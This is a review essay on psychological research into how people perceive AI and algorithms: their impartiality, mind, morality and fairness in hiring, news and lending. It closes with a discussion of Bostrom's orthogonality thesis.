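Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, built a more careful scale in three studies with 1,129 people in total. They defined the concept as an assumption that machines perform better, then ran an open-ended survey of 270 people. They used the definition and the answers to write a list of items, had another 448 people rate them, and grouped them with an exploratory factor analysis. Such groupings can reflect the quirks of one sample, so they gave the items to 411 more people and ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether new answers fit groups specified in advance.

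This produced a seven-item scale and six groups of descriptive labels: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Each of the seven items reflects the belief, so a person who holds it strongly should agree with all of them. The labels together make up the belief, but a person can apply some without the others, such as calling machines expert but not rigid.

The belief that machines are superior includes the associations "rigid" and "superfluous". "Fair" and "rigid" can describe the same behaviour, such as a lender's program never making an exception. If researchers offer only words of praise, they will miss people's unfavourable associations with machines. The six groups don't show how many people hold both favourable and unfavourable views, since some people may supply most of the praise and others most of the criticism.

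### Theory of machine

In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to work out what other people think and feel. By analogy, "theory of machine" refers to people's beliefs about what happens inside a machine when it makes a decision. Researchers can study these beliefs by asking people to predict how a machine will treat evidence.

A base rate is how common something is in general. People often neglect base rates in favour of details about the case in front of them. In a well-known problem, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are blue and 15 per cent are green. A witness to a hit-and-run, who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time, says the cab was green. Many people conclude that it probably was. But out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 green ones and 17 of the 85 blue ones green. Only 12 of the 29 cabs the witness would call green are green, so the chance that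 the witness is right is about 41 per cent.

In 2022 psychologists published six experiments in which Americans predicted the verdicts of a human judge and an autonomous computer. In the first four, with about 1,000 participants, a bus had killed a woman's dog. The evidence against the Blue Bus Company was either that it owned most of the buses in the area (85 per cent, for example) or that equally strong testimony pointed to a blue bus. A judge who cared only about the probability would treat the two kinds of evidence alike. Participants expected both judges to give more weight to testimony. The psychologists had predicted that participants would expect the computer, but not the human, to treat the evidence alike.

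The fifth experiment, with 707 people, described an accident involving a taxi and gave the opposite result. Participants expected the human to prefer testimony by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the computer to make no significant distinction. The earlier experiments had shown cartoon-like pictures of the judges, but this one used only text. So in the sixth experiment, with 935 people, the psychologists randomly varied whether participants saw the pictures. Without them, participants expected testimony to raise the human's willingness to punish by 0.72 points and the computer's by 0.05. With them, the figures were 0.76 and 0.47. The belief that humans and computers differ in this way is therefore not very firm, since pictures removed much of the difference. The pictures may have made people think of the computer as a character in a story.

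In all six experiments, participants also thought the computer would be more likely than the human to rule against the company, whichever kind of evidence it had. In the second experiment they rated the likelihood of a conviction at 5.30 out of 7 for the computer, 4.61 for another human and 4.36 for themselves. The psychologists suggest that people think a machine can't feel uncertain, so it won't hesitate. They did not test this explanation, but it would mean that people see the lack of feeling as a flaw in the machine's reasoning, because a judge who never hesitates may convict on evidence that should have given them doubts.

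### How much mind do people see in a machine?

Participants in the Dublin studies answered questions about "a typical AI", which could mean anything from a chess program to a talking robot. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked about 14 specific AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each of 975 Americans saw a random 13 of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. They rated each one's agency (whether it can plan and control itself) and experience (whether it can feel pleasure and pain). They also rated its moral agency (how wrong it would be for it to harm a person and how much blame it would deserve) and moral patiency (how wrong it would be to harm it and how much moral concern it deserves).

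| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4.0 | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.6 | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.3 | Roomba, 23.2 | Tesla Full Self-Driving car, 54.6 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.7 | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | 95.4 |

The ratings show that people see little feeling in machines. ChatGPT's score for experience did not differ significantly from a rock's, and even Jennie, a robotic puppy, scored far below an ant. The ratings also covered the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy.

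People also rated all 14 machines below an ant on agency, so they did not see them as powerful minds that merely lack feeling. This is consistent with the Dublin averages, because a machine can work purely by rules without having plans of its own, as a pocket calculator does. Agency ratings were higher in an influential 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues. According to Ladak and colleagues, its respondents placed a sociable robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and roughly level with a dead person on experience.

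Cicero ranked first on agency but fairly low on moral agency. The self-driving car ranked first on moral agency, about level with a chimpanzee, perhaps because a car, unlike a board-game program, can kill someone. A high moral agency score means that people would blame the car more if it behaved badly, not that they expected it to behave well. The descriptions probably also affected the ratings. Participants read that Cicero can negotiate and deceive, and that Jennie provides emotional support, so someone who had never heard of either was partly rating the description.

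### Have chatbots weakened the picture?

For most of the computer's history, people answering such questions had never had a conversation with a machine, but many now have. When Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29 per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction. Ladak and colleagues describe a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its answers to just three brief prompts.

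People still seem to believe that machines run on reason, even after the arrival of chatbots. The Dublin team received ethical approval in January 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so the participants who rated AI at 8.35 had time to hear of chatbots, though they may not have used one. Chatbots can also seem mechanical in a new way. One participant in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) compared a chatbot's replies to "very well-written answers in a textbook", and thought an expert or professor would have answered more colloquially.

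Estimates of how many people think AI can feel vary widely with the question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults on whether AI has subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels from a point of view of its own. Among those who estimated the probability for particular dates, the median was 5 per cent for 2024, 30 per cent for 2034 and 60 per cent for 2100. The mean for 2024 was 16 per cent, because a minority gave much higher figures. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a study in which most Americans were willing to attribute some possibility of consciousness to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. This is compatible with a median of 5 per cent, which means that at least half of those who gave an estimate put the probability at 5 per cent or more, and so allowed "some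 possibility".

The same survey found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge. The answer about judges is more surprising, since it seems to conflict with the hope that a machine will judge well because it feels nothing. Most AI researchers who answered the same questions did not think either job required subjective experience.

Chatbots may have damaged computers' reputation for accuracy. In the 1970s, about two-thirds of American adults in one poll agreed that computers were mostly error-free. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 Americans about generative AI, which produces text and images. Only 25.6 per cent agreed that it can distinguish true from false, and 20.2 per cent that it can distinguish right from wrong. About three-quarters agreed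 that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive. The questions in the two polls differ too much to measure a decline, and a computer that processes payrolls is very different from a chatbot. But 41.5 per cent still agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do, which is close to the old idea of a machine that follows its program.

The public is still most reluctant to credit machines with feeling. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 83 per cent agreed that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. The poll took this wording from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV but did not mention him. The figure may be inflated, because people tend to agree with pollsters' statements, and this one combined four ideas.

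An experiment with 233 people suggests that the label "AI" no longer has the same effect on everyone. In *Normalizing AI*, Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) showed each participant a short factual tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The more strongly participants endorsed the machine heuristic, the more objective and less biased they rated the source, but whether the source was human or AI made no significant difference overall. A difference appeared only among strong believers in the heuristic, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. If the groups were about equal, each label had fewer than 120 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a small overall effect.

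People also disagree about what they want from AI. *AI humanizers, pragmatists, skeptics* (Mays and Novozhilova, 2026) sorted 601 survey participants into three groups by their attitudes. "Humanizers" look for empathy and social interaction, "pragmatists" look for cognitive abilities, and "skeptics" prefer a machine that has few human traits and sticks to its task. A chatbot that expresses sympathy might please the first group and annoy the third, even if everyone in both groups believed it felt nothing.

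## Do people expect machines to be impartial?

Someone can think that a machine reasons without feeling and still expect it to favour some people over others. In March and April 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries for its yearly AI Monitor. Fifty-five per cent agreed that they trust AI not to discriminate or show bias towards any group of people, and 47 per cent agreed with the same statement about people.

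| Per cent who agree, 2026 | Trust AI not to discriminate | Trust people not to discriminate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-country average | 55 | 47 | +8 |
| Brazil | 57 | 31 | +26 |
| United States | 41 | 38 | +3 |
| Great Britain | 38 | 41 | −3 |

Brazil's gap of 26 points is larger than average almost entirely because Brazilians trust people less. They trust people 16 points less than the average, and AI only two points more. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) treats the low British figure for AI as part of a "deep-seated trust deficit". But the British and American gaps differ by six points, half because Britons trust AI less and half because they trust people more. The gap therefore reflects people's opinion of one another as much as their opinion of machines.

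National percentages also don't show how many individuals trust AI more than people. On average, 55 per cent of respondents trust AI and 47 per cent trust people, so the share who trust AI but not people could be anywhere from 8 to 53 per cent. The comparison is also a little unfair to humans, because "people" includes any bigots a respondent has met, while a job applicant usually faces one recruiter with a professional reputation to protect.

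These opinions have hardly moved since 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which collects the Ipsos results, puts trust in AI's fairness at 56 per cent in 2023 and 54 per cent in 2024. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports 54 per cent for AI and 45 per cent for people in 2025. Ipsos changes its list of countries between surveys, so shifts of one or two points mean little. Chatbots became part of daily life for many respondents over these three years, apparently without making AI seem much more or less biased.

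### Impartial, but not always welcome

In 2022 management researchers in Ireland, Canada and New Zealand published three studies of what people think of AI that allocates scarce things, such as jobs or loans. In one study they asked 119 people to imagine applying to two companies. An experienced human resources manager would judge the application at one company, and an AI program would judge it at the other. On average, participants expected the program to be more impartial, giving a rating of 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the manager) to +10 (the program).

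Even so, 77 per cent chose the manager. They also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting the job, which may explain the choice. "The machine doesn't take into account my charm," one participant wrote. An impartial judge protects applicants from prejudice, but also removes any advantage they get from being likeable or similar to the interviewer. Of those who chose the program, 93 per cent said they did so because it would be less biased.

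If people value impartiality mainly as protection, they should prefer a machine when they expect a human to be prejudiced against them. The researchers tested this with 369 people and four decisions: hiring, layoffs, university admission and a loan. When the human decision-maker was biased in the participant's favour, 63 per cent chose the human. When the human was biased against the participant, only 19 per cent did. When participants didn't know the direction of the bias, 63 per cent chose the program.

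However, the researchers had told participants that the program showed no demographic preferences. So this experiment shows how much people want an impartial judge when a biased one might hurt them, but not whether they expect a machine to be impartial.

The third study left that to the participants. The 318 people imagined being a retail manager applying for a new post, and chose between an interview with the current manager and one with an AI. The AI was chosen by 19 per cent of the half who imagined that their industry respected them, and by 41 per cent of those who imagined that it looked down on them. Seeing a human as biased therefore shifts people towards AI, though most people here still preferred the human. The size of the shift is hard to attribute to impartiality alone, because participants in the low-status group had also just listed three drawbacks of their current job and felt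 less qualified than the others. Some may have chosen the AI to avoid an embarrassing conversation.

### Why a machine might seem less biased

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) trace the belief that machines are impartial to the idea that an algorithm applies its rules without regard to who someone is, while a human notices the person. When a decision leaves women or a racial minority worse off, people are therefore less likely to call it biased if an algorithm made it than if a human did. They also found that this belief makes people more willing to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against a possibly discriminatory outcome. This makes sense, because someone who trusts the procedure has to explain the unequal result in some other way. For example, someone who believes that hiring software treated everyone alike may conclude that it rejected most of the women because they were worse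 candidates.

This belief overlooks that a machine can ignore the individual and still discriminate by group. The Finnish lender's scoring system did not assess the applicant as an individual, and it discriminated against him because of the groups he belonged to. A human clerk who looked at him more closely might have treated him more fairly.

In seven studies reported in *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination*, Jago and Laurin (2022) found that people assume algorithms discriminate less than humans because they see algorithms as more accurate and less emotional. This is close to the popular argument that a machine without feelings favours nobody, but it adds accuracy as a second reason.

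The two accounts sometimes imply different behavior. Suppose women in some town repay loans more often than men. A program that ignores who the applicant is would leave sex out, while one designed only to predict accurately would use it and turn down some reliable men. People who expect machines to be impartial because machines are accurate may not have noticed that accuracy can require treating groups differently. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts by telling participants that a program predicts better when it takes sex into account, then asking whether they expect it to do so.

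### Less outrage when an algorithm discriminates

A third explanation is that people think machines have no prejudice to act on. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies that tested this explanation, most of them about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. In most of these, the cause was the first stage of screening, which rated applicants from one to five stars. Typically, half of the participants read that a human resources specialist had systematically given women fewer stars, and the other half read that a self-learning algorithm had. The researchers based the case on a recruiting tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped because it marked down women's applications.

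In the first study, 230 people rated what had happened on scales from 0 to 100. They gave the algorithm 54 for prejudice and the human 72 (d = 0.69), and for objectivity they gave the algorithm 51 and the human 25 (d = 1.04), even though they had read that both had done exactly the same thing to women. The difference in objectivity ratings may be reasonable, because the questions asked whether the screener was data-driven, relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions. A biased algorithm can be all three if its data record past discrimination. Participants still recognized that the algorithm had discriminated, scoring it at 80 for discriminating, against 89 for the human (d = 0.41).

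The second study measured moral outrage, meaning anger and disgust at the discrimination. Among 770 people, outrage averaged 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the human (d = 0.42). The researchers call this difference the "algorithmic outrage deficit". In a mediation analysis, the algorithm's lower prejudice ratings accounted for the whole difference.

This effect is probably smaller than 0.42 in the general population. The researchers found no significant difference among their first 240 participants, so they registered a plan to recruit more, and then found a significant difference. The same thing happened in a later study. Five further replications on discrimination by race, age and gender all found less outrage at the algorithm. The effect was largest (0.80) in the smallest sample, of 122 people, and smallest (0.26) in a sample of about 1,500 people selected to resemble the British population.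 Small samples give erratic results, so 0.26 is the better guide. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that a random person who read about the human would be more outraged than a random person who read about the algorithm about 57 per cent of the time.

Mediation analysis can't show that beliefs about prejudice cause the difference in outrage, so Bigman and colleagues also tried to change those beliefs. They told some participants that the algorithm came from a company known for being hostile to women, and others that it came from a company founded by women that paid both sexes equally. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.83 for the algorithm from the sexist company, almost the same as for a human who discriminated (5.85), and 4.96 for the algorithm from the egalitarian company. People therefore seem willing to see prejudice in a machine if they can trace it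 to the people who made it. The researchers acknowledge that participants may simply have disliked the sexist company, and that this dislike affected their other answers.

The next experiment did not mention the programmers. Some participants read that the algorithm was like a human being who develops tastes and forms opinions, and others read that it was a tool that computes information. The first description raised ratings of prejudice from 46 to 60, but outrage was 52 in both groups. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people see a humanlike machine as more prejudiced but also trust and forgive it more, so the two effects cancelled out. They may be right, but they had predicted more outrage. Most of their data fit the explanation that algorithms provoke less outrage because they seem less prejudiced, but this experiment was its cleanest test and did not support it.

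### Does the company escape blame?

The evidence is mixed on whether a company can protect itself by letting software make controversial decisions, partly because many people already dislike the use of algorithms in hiring. Bigman and colleagues asked 458 people how outraged they were at a company before and after they learned of discrimination in its hiring. Beforehand, outrage was 24 out of 100 if the company used an algorithm and 11 if it used a human. Afterwards it was 65 and 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Outrage rose less in the algorithm group, but only because it had started higher.

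A machine's lack of motives apparently reduces praise as well as blame. When another group of participants compared two companies, they judged the one that used an algorithm a little less harshly for discriminating (54 against 60). They also gave it less credit when its screening favoured women and put it among the best in the industry for gender equality (42 against 51).

The difference was larger when participants judged legal liability. The researchers told 225 men that rejected female applicants were suing the company for intentional discrimination under the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Agreement that the company was liable averaged 49 when an algorithm had rejected the applicants and 67 when a human had. But participants had read that such a lawsuit requires proof of intentional prejudice, so those who saw no prejudice in an algorithm were applying the rule as they understood it. US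 law also allows claims against practices that disadvantage a group without any intent, and the researchers did not ask about those.

Using an algorithm seems to give public bodies less protection from blame. Researchers in public administration reported in 2025 that citizens held public organisations no less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. This doesn't contradict the findings on outrage, since someone can hold an agency fully responsible without being angry. Citizens also held an organisation more responsible if it had developed the algorithm itself than if an outside supplier had, which suggests that officials who want to avoid blame would gain more from buying a biased system than from building one.

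If outrage is a response to malice, people are right to feel less of it towards a program, and Bigman and colleagues do not call the weaker outrage irrational. But rejected applicants lose the same jobs either way, and a single program can reject far more of them than one recruiter could. The researchers worry that people will do less to oppose discrimination that doesn't make them angry. Akay's (2025) master's thesis, *Yapay Zekâ Ayrımcılık Yaptığında* ("When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates"), looked for such an effect. Participants found AI that discriminated against women less threatening than humans who did. However, reading about either kind of discrimination did not change their intentions to take collective action, compared with a control group. Because even human discrimination had no effect on these intentions, the study can't show whether people would protest less when AI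 discriminates.

### Does an AI byline make news seem less biased?

Many readers think journalists are biased, so news is a natural place to look for the belief that machines are impartial. People with strong views tend to see even a balanced report as slanted against their side, which researchers call the hostile media effect. In *The Str(AI)ght Scoop*, Joshua Cloudy, Jaime Banks and Nicholas Bowman tested whether attributing a story to AI would weaken this effect. They found that it did so indirectly, by leading readers to think of machine-like traits such as objectivity. Readers who thought of these traits saw less bias in the story, although, as with other mediation results, this link is only a correlation.

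Other experiments have found little or no effect. In Jung, Piercy and Spence's experiment with tweets, the label made no significant difference overall. For *Or They Could Just Not Use It?*, Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed American readers real AI-generated articles. On average, readers considered news with an AI label less trustworthy, but they did not rate the articles themselves as less accurate or less fair. If people expected AI to be impartial, as Bigman's participants did, the label should have made the articles seem fairer.

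Andreas Graefe and Nina Bohlken reached a similar conclusion about credibility, which is broader than freedom from bias. Their *Automated Journalism* (2020) combined 12 studies, with 4,473 participants in total, and found no overall difference between automated and human-written news. In experiments that varied what readers were told about the author, readers considered articles more credible when they thought a human had written them.

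An AI byline has at most a weak effect on perceived bias, and only under some conditions. The belief that machines are impartial may show up more clearly in hiring because rejected applicants see only the result and have to rely on a general idea of how humans and machines decide, while readers can judge an article for themselves. Another possible reason is that a recruiter can be prejudiced against the applicant personally, whereas a journalist's bias rarely affects a particular reader's prospects. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving readers only a headline and a byline and checking whether the AI label has a larger effect.

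### Who holds the belief?

Jago and Laurin found that people were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them when they thought they might otherwise face discrimination. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, studied this among women in three experiments with 1,107 participants in total. In one, unemployed women chose whether a person or an algorithm would assess their chances of finding work, with incentives to make the choice more than hypothetical. They chose the algorithm more often when the alternative was a man than when it was a woman. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the women expected of the human.

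Pethig and Kroenung attribute the result to "relative algorithmic objectivity", the difference between how objective the algorithm seems and how objective the human seems. Brazil's large gap in the Ipsos survey is the same kind of difference. A woman who picks the algorithm may therefore have a low opinion of it and an even lower opinion of the man.

Relative judgments of this kind help explain findings on race that seem to conflict. Bonezzi and Ostinelli report that members of stigmatised groups, like the general population, see algorithms as less biased than humans. But in a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 4,594 American adults, cited in *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026), 45 per cent of Black respondents considered financial algorithms unfair, compared with 25 per cent of White respondents. For algorithms in criminal justice, the figures were 61 and 49 per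 cent. Both findings can be true, because Black Americans may distrust the software more than White Americans do, but distrust loan officers and parole boards even more than the software.

Members of these groups react against a biased algorithm, at least under some conditions. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti told 191 women about a recruiting algorithm that favoured either men or women. Their attitude to the company averaged 2.53 on a seven-point scale when the algorithm favoured men and 3.55 when it favoured women. This doesn't contradict Bigman and colleagues, because the study had no human recruiter for comparison, and the women might have been even angrier at a man who did the same.

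The reason for the discrimination matters too. In another of their experiments, 366 African Americans read about a hospital chain whose facial recognition system had made mistakes when letting new doctors into its buildings. Among participants who read that the system had discriminated against Black doctors and learned that its training data were unrepresentative, willingness to recommend the hospital averaged 3.24 out of 7. Without that explanation it averaged 4.04, which was about half a standard deviation higher and no lower than among participants who read that the system had favoured Black doctors. People may excuse a machine's apparent bias until they learn what caused it.

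Sarial-Abi and Giannetti argue that members of these groups object when an algorithm seems to sort people into social categories the way humans do. Participants got that impression from unrepresentative data and from proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race. They did not get it from rules based on accurate statistics about a group, apparently because they saw statistics as objective. This distinction is risky because the Finnish lender's discriminatory points table also rested on real population data.

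Some evidence suggests that people harmed by a biased algorithm are less forgiving than bystanders. In the large British replication by Bigman and colleagues, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did. The drop among women was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is only suggestive. Utz (2024) found a related difference in experiments on biased algorithms, where women rated an unfair algorithm as less fair than men did.

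Knowing about AI doesn't necessarily weaken the belief. Bigman and colleagues surveyed 155 technology workers in Norway and again found less outrage at an algorithm than at a human (d = 0.34). The gap was widest among those who said they knew more about AI than the average Norwegian, and it disappeared among those who claimed to know the least. The sample was small and the workers rated their own knowledge, but if the belief were just ignorance, the gap should have been widest among those who knew the least. People who know that an algorithm learns from data may find it easier to blame the data.

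*Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* reports an experiment in which some of the 716 participants learned about systemic injustice in earlier hiring decisions before judging a hiring algorithm. This information made participants from historically advantaged groups more negative about discriminatory algorithms, but not participants from disadvantaged groups. For people who already knew how human recruiters had treated them, the reminder may have made the algorithm look better by comparison.

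## Do people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral?

A person can trust a hiring program to ignore an applicant's sex without believing that a more intelligent program would be more moral. Myers and Everett tested for that second belief in nine studies with 3,895 participants. They preregistered all nine, so readers can tell which tests were planned in advance. The participants in the five main studies lived in the UK. Most of them read how intelligent a person or an AI was, then said how moral they expected that person or AI to be.

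### Tom, OmegaAI and a sudden breakthrough

In Study 1a, each of 695 participants read about either Tom, the invented man, or OmegaAI, the invented system. About half read that experts had tested the agent and found it either "extremely high in intelligence" or very low, and were asked to assume the experts were right. They then rated the agent's morality on a seven-point scale. They expected the highly intelligent agents to be more moral, with an effect size of about d = 0.7.

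In Study 1b, 739 people rated the same agent twice, first when it had very little intelligence and again after a breakthrough had increased it. OmegaAI's breakthrough was an advance in machine learning. Tom took a pill and went from "very low intelligence to being intelligent at a super-human level". The published coefficients imply that Tom's morality rating rose by about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

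Myers and Everett suggest that people think human morality is intuitive and so takes little intelligence, but expect a machine to have to work out what is right. A slow-witted man can be kind, but a program that can barely process a sentence hardly seems capable of kindness or cruelty. If so, part of the 1.1 points reflects how little morality people see in a very stupid machine, rather than how much they see in a brilliant one.

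### Intelligence as skill at reaching goals

In the first studies, Myers and Everett defined intelligence broadly, to include the ability to understand the world. Moral rules are part of the world, so people could reasonably expect a more intelligent machine to understand them better. For the last three studies, they therefore used the narrow definition, skill at achieving whatever goals one has, and asked about moral competence and moral motivation separately. A machine that gets better at pursuing arbitrary goals may well learn people's moral rules, if only to predict what people will do, but it has no obvious reason to start caring about those rules.

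Participants expected both moral competence and moral motivation to increase with intelligence. In Study 2a (353 participants), which compared high and low intelligence, the effect was very large for moral competence (d ≈ 2.0) and large for moral motivation (d ≈ 0.9). Study 2b (362 participants) repeated the sudden breakthrough. Moral competence rose by about 2.5 points out of seven for both Tom and OmegaAI, while moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom (d = 0.56) and 1.75 for OmegaAI (d = 1.07).

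In Study 3, 365 people rated how the breakthrough would change Tom or OmegaAI, using sliders from −50 ("drastically reduced") to 50 ("drastically increased"), with 0 for no change. The effects for OmegaAI were d = 1.25 for moral competence and d = 0.92 for moral motivation, where d is the average expected change divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 82 per cent of people expected OmegaAI to become at least slightly more motivated to do right.

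The evidence for OmegaAI's larger gain is weaker than the evidence for the basic effect. The larger gain appeared when people rated the same agent before and after a breakthrough, but not in Study 2a's ratings of moral motivation. In Study 3, the expected changes for Tom were practically the same, at 1.25 and 0.89. So people link intelligence to morality in machines, but it isn't clear that the link is stronger for machines than for humans.

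### More trust, but not reliably less fear

In Study 2b, OmegaAI's trustworthiness rating rose by about two points (d = 1.05), while Tom's hardly changed. Participants had trusted Tom about 1.8 points more than OmegaAI before the breakthroughs, and afterwards they trusted the two about equally. Perhaps people can imagine a brilliant man with cruel intentions more easily than a cruel machine, so Tom's new intelligence reassured them less.

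Perceived danger followed no such pattern.

| Study | What participants read | Danger from OmegaAI | Danger from Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | High or low intelligence | No change | Lower when intelligent |
| 1b | Sudden rise in intelligence | Did not fall | Rose |
| 2a | High or low intelligence | No clear change | No clear change |
| 2b | Sudden rise in intelligence | Fell slightly (d = −0.17) | Rose (d = 0.29) |
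| 3 | Sudden rise, with direct questions about change | Rose (d = 0.46) | Rose (d = 0.20) |

Danger from AI also rose in three of the four pilot studies. The table shows only one fall for OmegaAI, and the evidence for it is weak. Myers and Everett calculated a Bayes factor of about 1, which means the data fit "no change" about as well as "some change".

Myers and Everett think that two effects oppose each other. A more intelligent machine can do more damage, but people also expect it to be less inclined to. The answers in Study 3 fit this account, since participants who expected a bigger rise in moral motivation also tended to expect more trustworthiness and less danger, though this is only a correlation. It is still coherent to trust something more and also think it more dangerous. For example, most people would rather hire a skilled locksmith than a clumsy one, even though they know the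 skilled one would be better at burglary.

The results for Tom suggest that how suddenly intelligence changes also matters. In Study 1a, a highly intelligent Tom seemed less dangerous than an unintelligent one. But when Tom became superhuman by taking a pill, he seemed more dangerous than before. Studies that describe an AI as rapidly becoming superintelligent may provoke the same alarm.

### Is it a halo, or something else?

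The simplest explanation is the halo effect. Myers and Everett doubt that it is the full explanation, partly because making an agent more moral raised its perceived intelligence more than making it more intelligent raised its perceived morality. But this asymmetry comes from Tom. Making him more moral raised his intelligence rating by about 0.55 points, while making him more intelligent raised his morality rating by only 0.2. For OmegaAI, both increases were close to one point, as we would expect from a halo effect. The danger ratings are better evidence against a halo effect, because a good general impression should have made the more intelligent machine seem safer, and mostly it didn't seem safer. Even so, the machine's greater power to do harm could be cancelling out a halo effect.

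People may also be applying to machines what they have learned from one another. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018), in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, argue that moral and cognitive abilities are intertwined in humans. A longer attention span can improve someone's moral behaviour, and dealing with other people can sharpen their thinking. Humans also depend on cooperation, so an intelligent person usually has practical reasons not to cheat others. If participants were only carrying this over to machines, the effect should be about as strong for OmegaAI as for Tom, which it was in Study 3 but not in Study 1b. Myers and Everett propose asking about animals or imaginary aliens to help show whether people link intelligence with morality in any mind.

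A third possibility is that participants assumed OmegaAI had responsible developers. One pilot study could easily have encouraged this assumption, since it illustrated the AI's intelligence with a breakthrough in vaccine research. The main studies used neutral descriptions, and the before-and-after versions attributed the change to an advance in intelligence alone. Myers and Everett think this makes the explanation less likely, and add that the explanation is perhaps harder to apply to the findings on Tom. However, the effect could have different causes in Tom and OmegaAI. The descriptions didn't say what OmegaAI was for, and anyone who pictured a helpful assistant would expect a more capable version to be more helpful. People do take a machine's makers into account, as Bigman and colleagues found when they attributed a hiring algorithm to a sexist company. Researchers could test the explanation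 by telling some participants that fraudsters had built OmegaAI. If people still expected its moral motivation to rise with its intelligence, the assumption of good developers couldn't be the reason.

Studies 1a and 1b measured morality with a single ambiguous question, "How moral do you think OmegaAI is?" Some participants may have understood "moral" as good, and others as capable of being held to moral standards. The second reading would fit Ladak and colleagues' finding that ratings of a thing's agency correlated with ratings of its moral agency, which covers how much blame it would deserve. The later studies averaged three questions about motivation, including the ambiguous one about fairness. Publishing the results for each question would show whether people expect a smarter machine to care more about helping others or merely to be less biased.

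Some people may also rate a machine's motives highly because they can't think of any bad ones. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants considered an AI that either checked whether others followed moral rules or made moral decisions itself. In the first group, 35 per cent mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent in the second. A participant filling in a seven-point scale might not distinguish having no bad motives from having good ones. This can't explain the effect of intelligence, though, because an unintelligent machine also lacks ulterior motives.

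The instructions may have inflated the effect too. Participants in Study 1a were asked what they expected OmegaAI to be like "given" its high intelligence, and that wording implies that its intelligence is relevant. People who rate the same agent twice, with one new fact in between, can also guess that the researcher expects a change.

### Enhanced humans and the ceiling on machine morality

Myers and Everett cite one contrary finding. In 2022, Koverola and colleagues reported that people associated superhuman cognitive ability with immorality when a person had gained it through brain technology, and saw the enhanced person as less human. Myers and Everett suggest that tampering with a human body seems unnatural or impure, a worry that doesn't arise for software. But Tom, in their own study, became superhuman by taking a pill, which also seems unnatural, and his moral ratings went up. Tom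 started with very low intelligence, though, so readers may have seen the pill partly as a treatment. A study could test this by describing two men who take the same pill, one who starts with low intelligence and one who starts with average intelligence.

People can expect an intelligent machine to be more moral than a stupid one and still not expect it to be more moral than a person. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 286 people rated how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale whose midpoint, 3, meant "somewhat". Willingness to ask an AI for moral advice averaged 2.38. Likewise, participants in Study 2a rated Tom higher than OmegaAI for both moral competence and moral motivation.

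### The orthogonality thesis

Whether these people are mistaken depends partly on a philosophical dispute. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. On this view, a superintelligent machine could aim only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

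Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is roughly the definition Myers and Everett gave their later participants. The same planning ability can serve a charity or a paperclip factory. David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire gives Bostrom's thesis some support. If Hume is right, learning what is good won't make a machine want it. But the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire.

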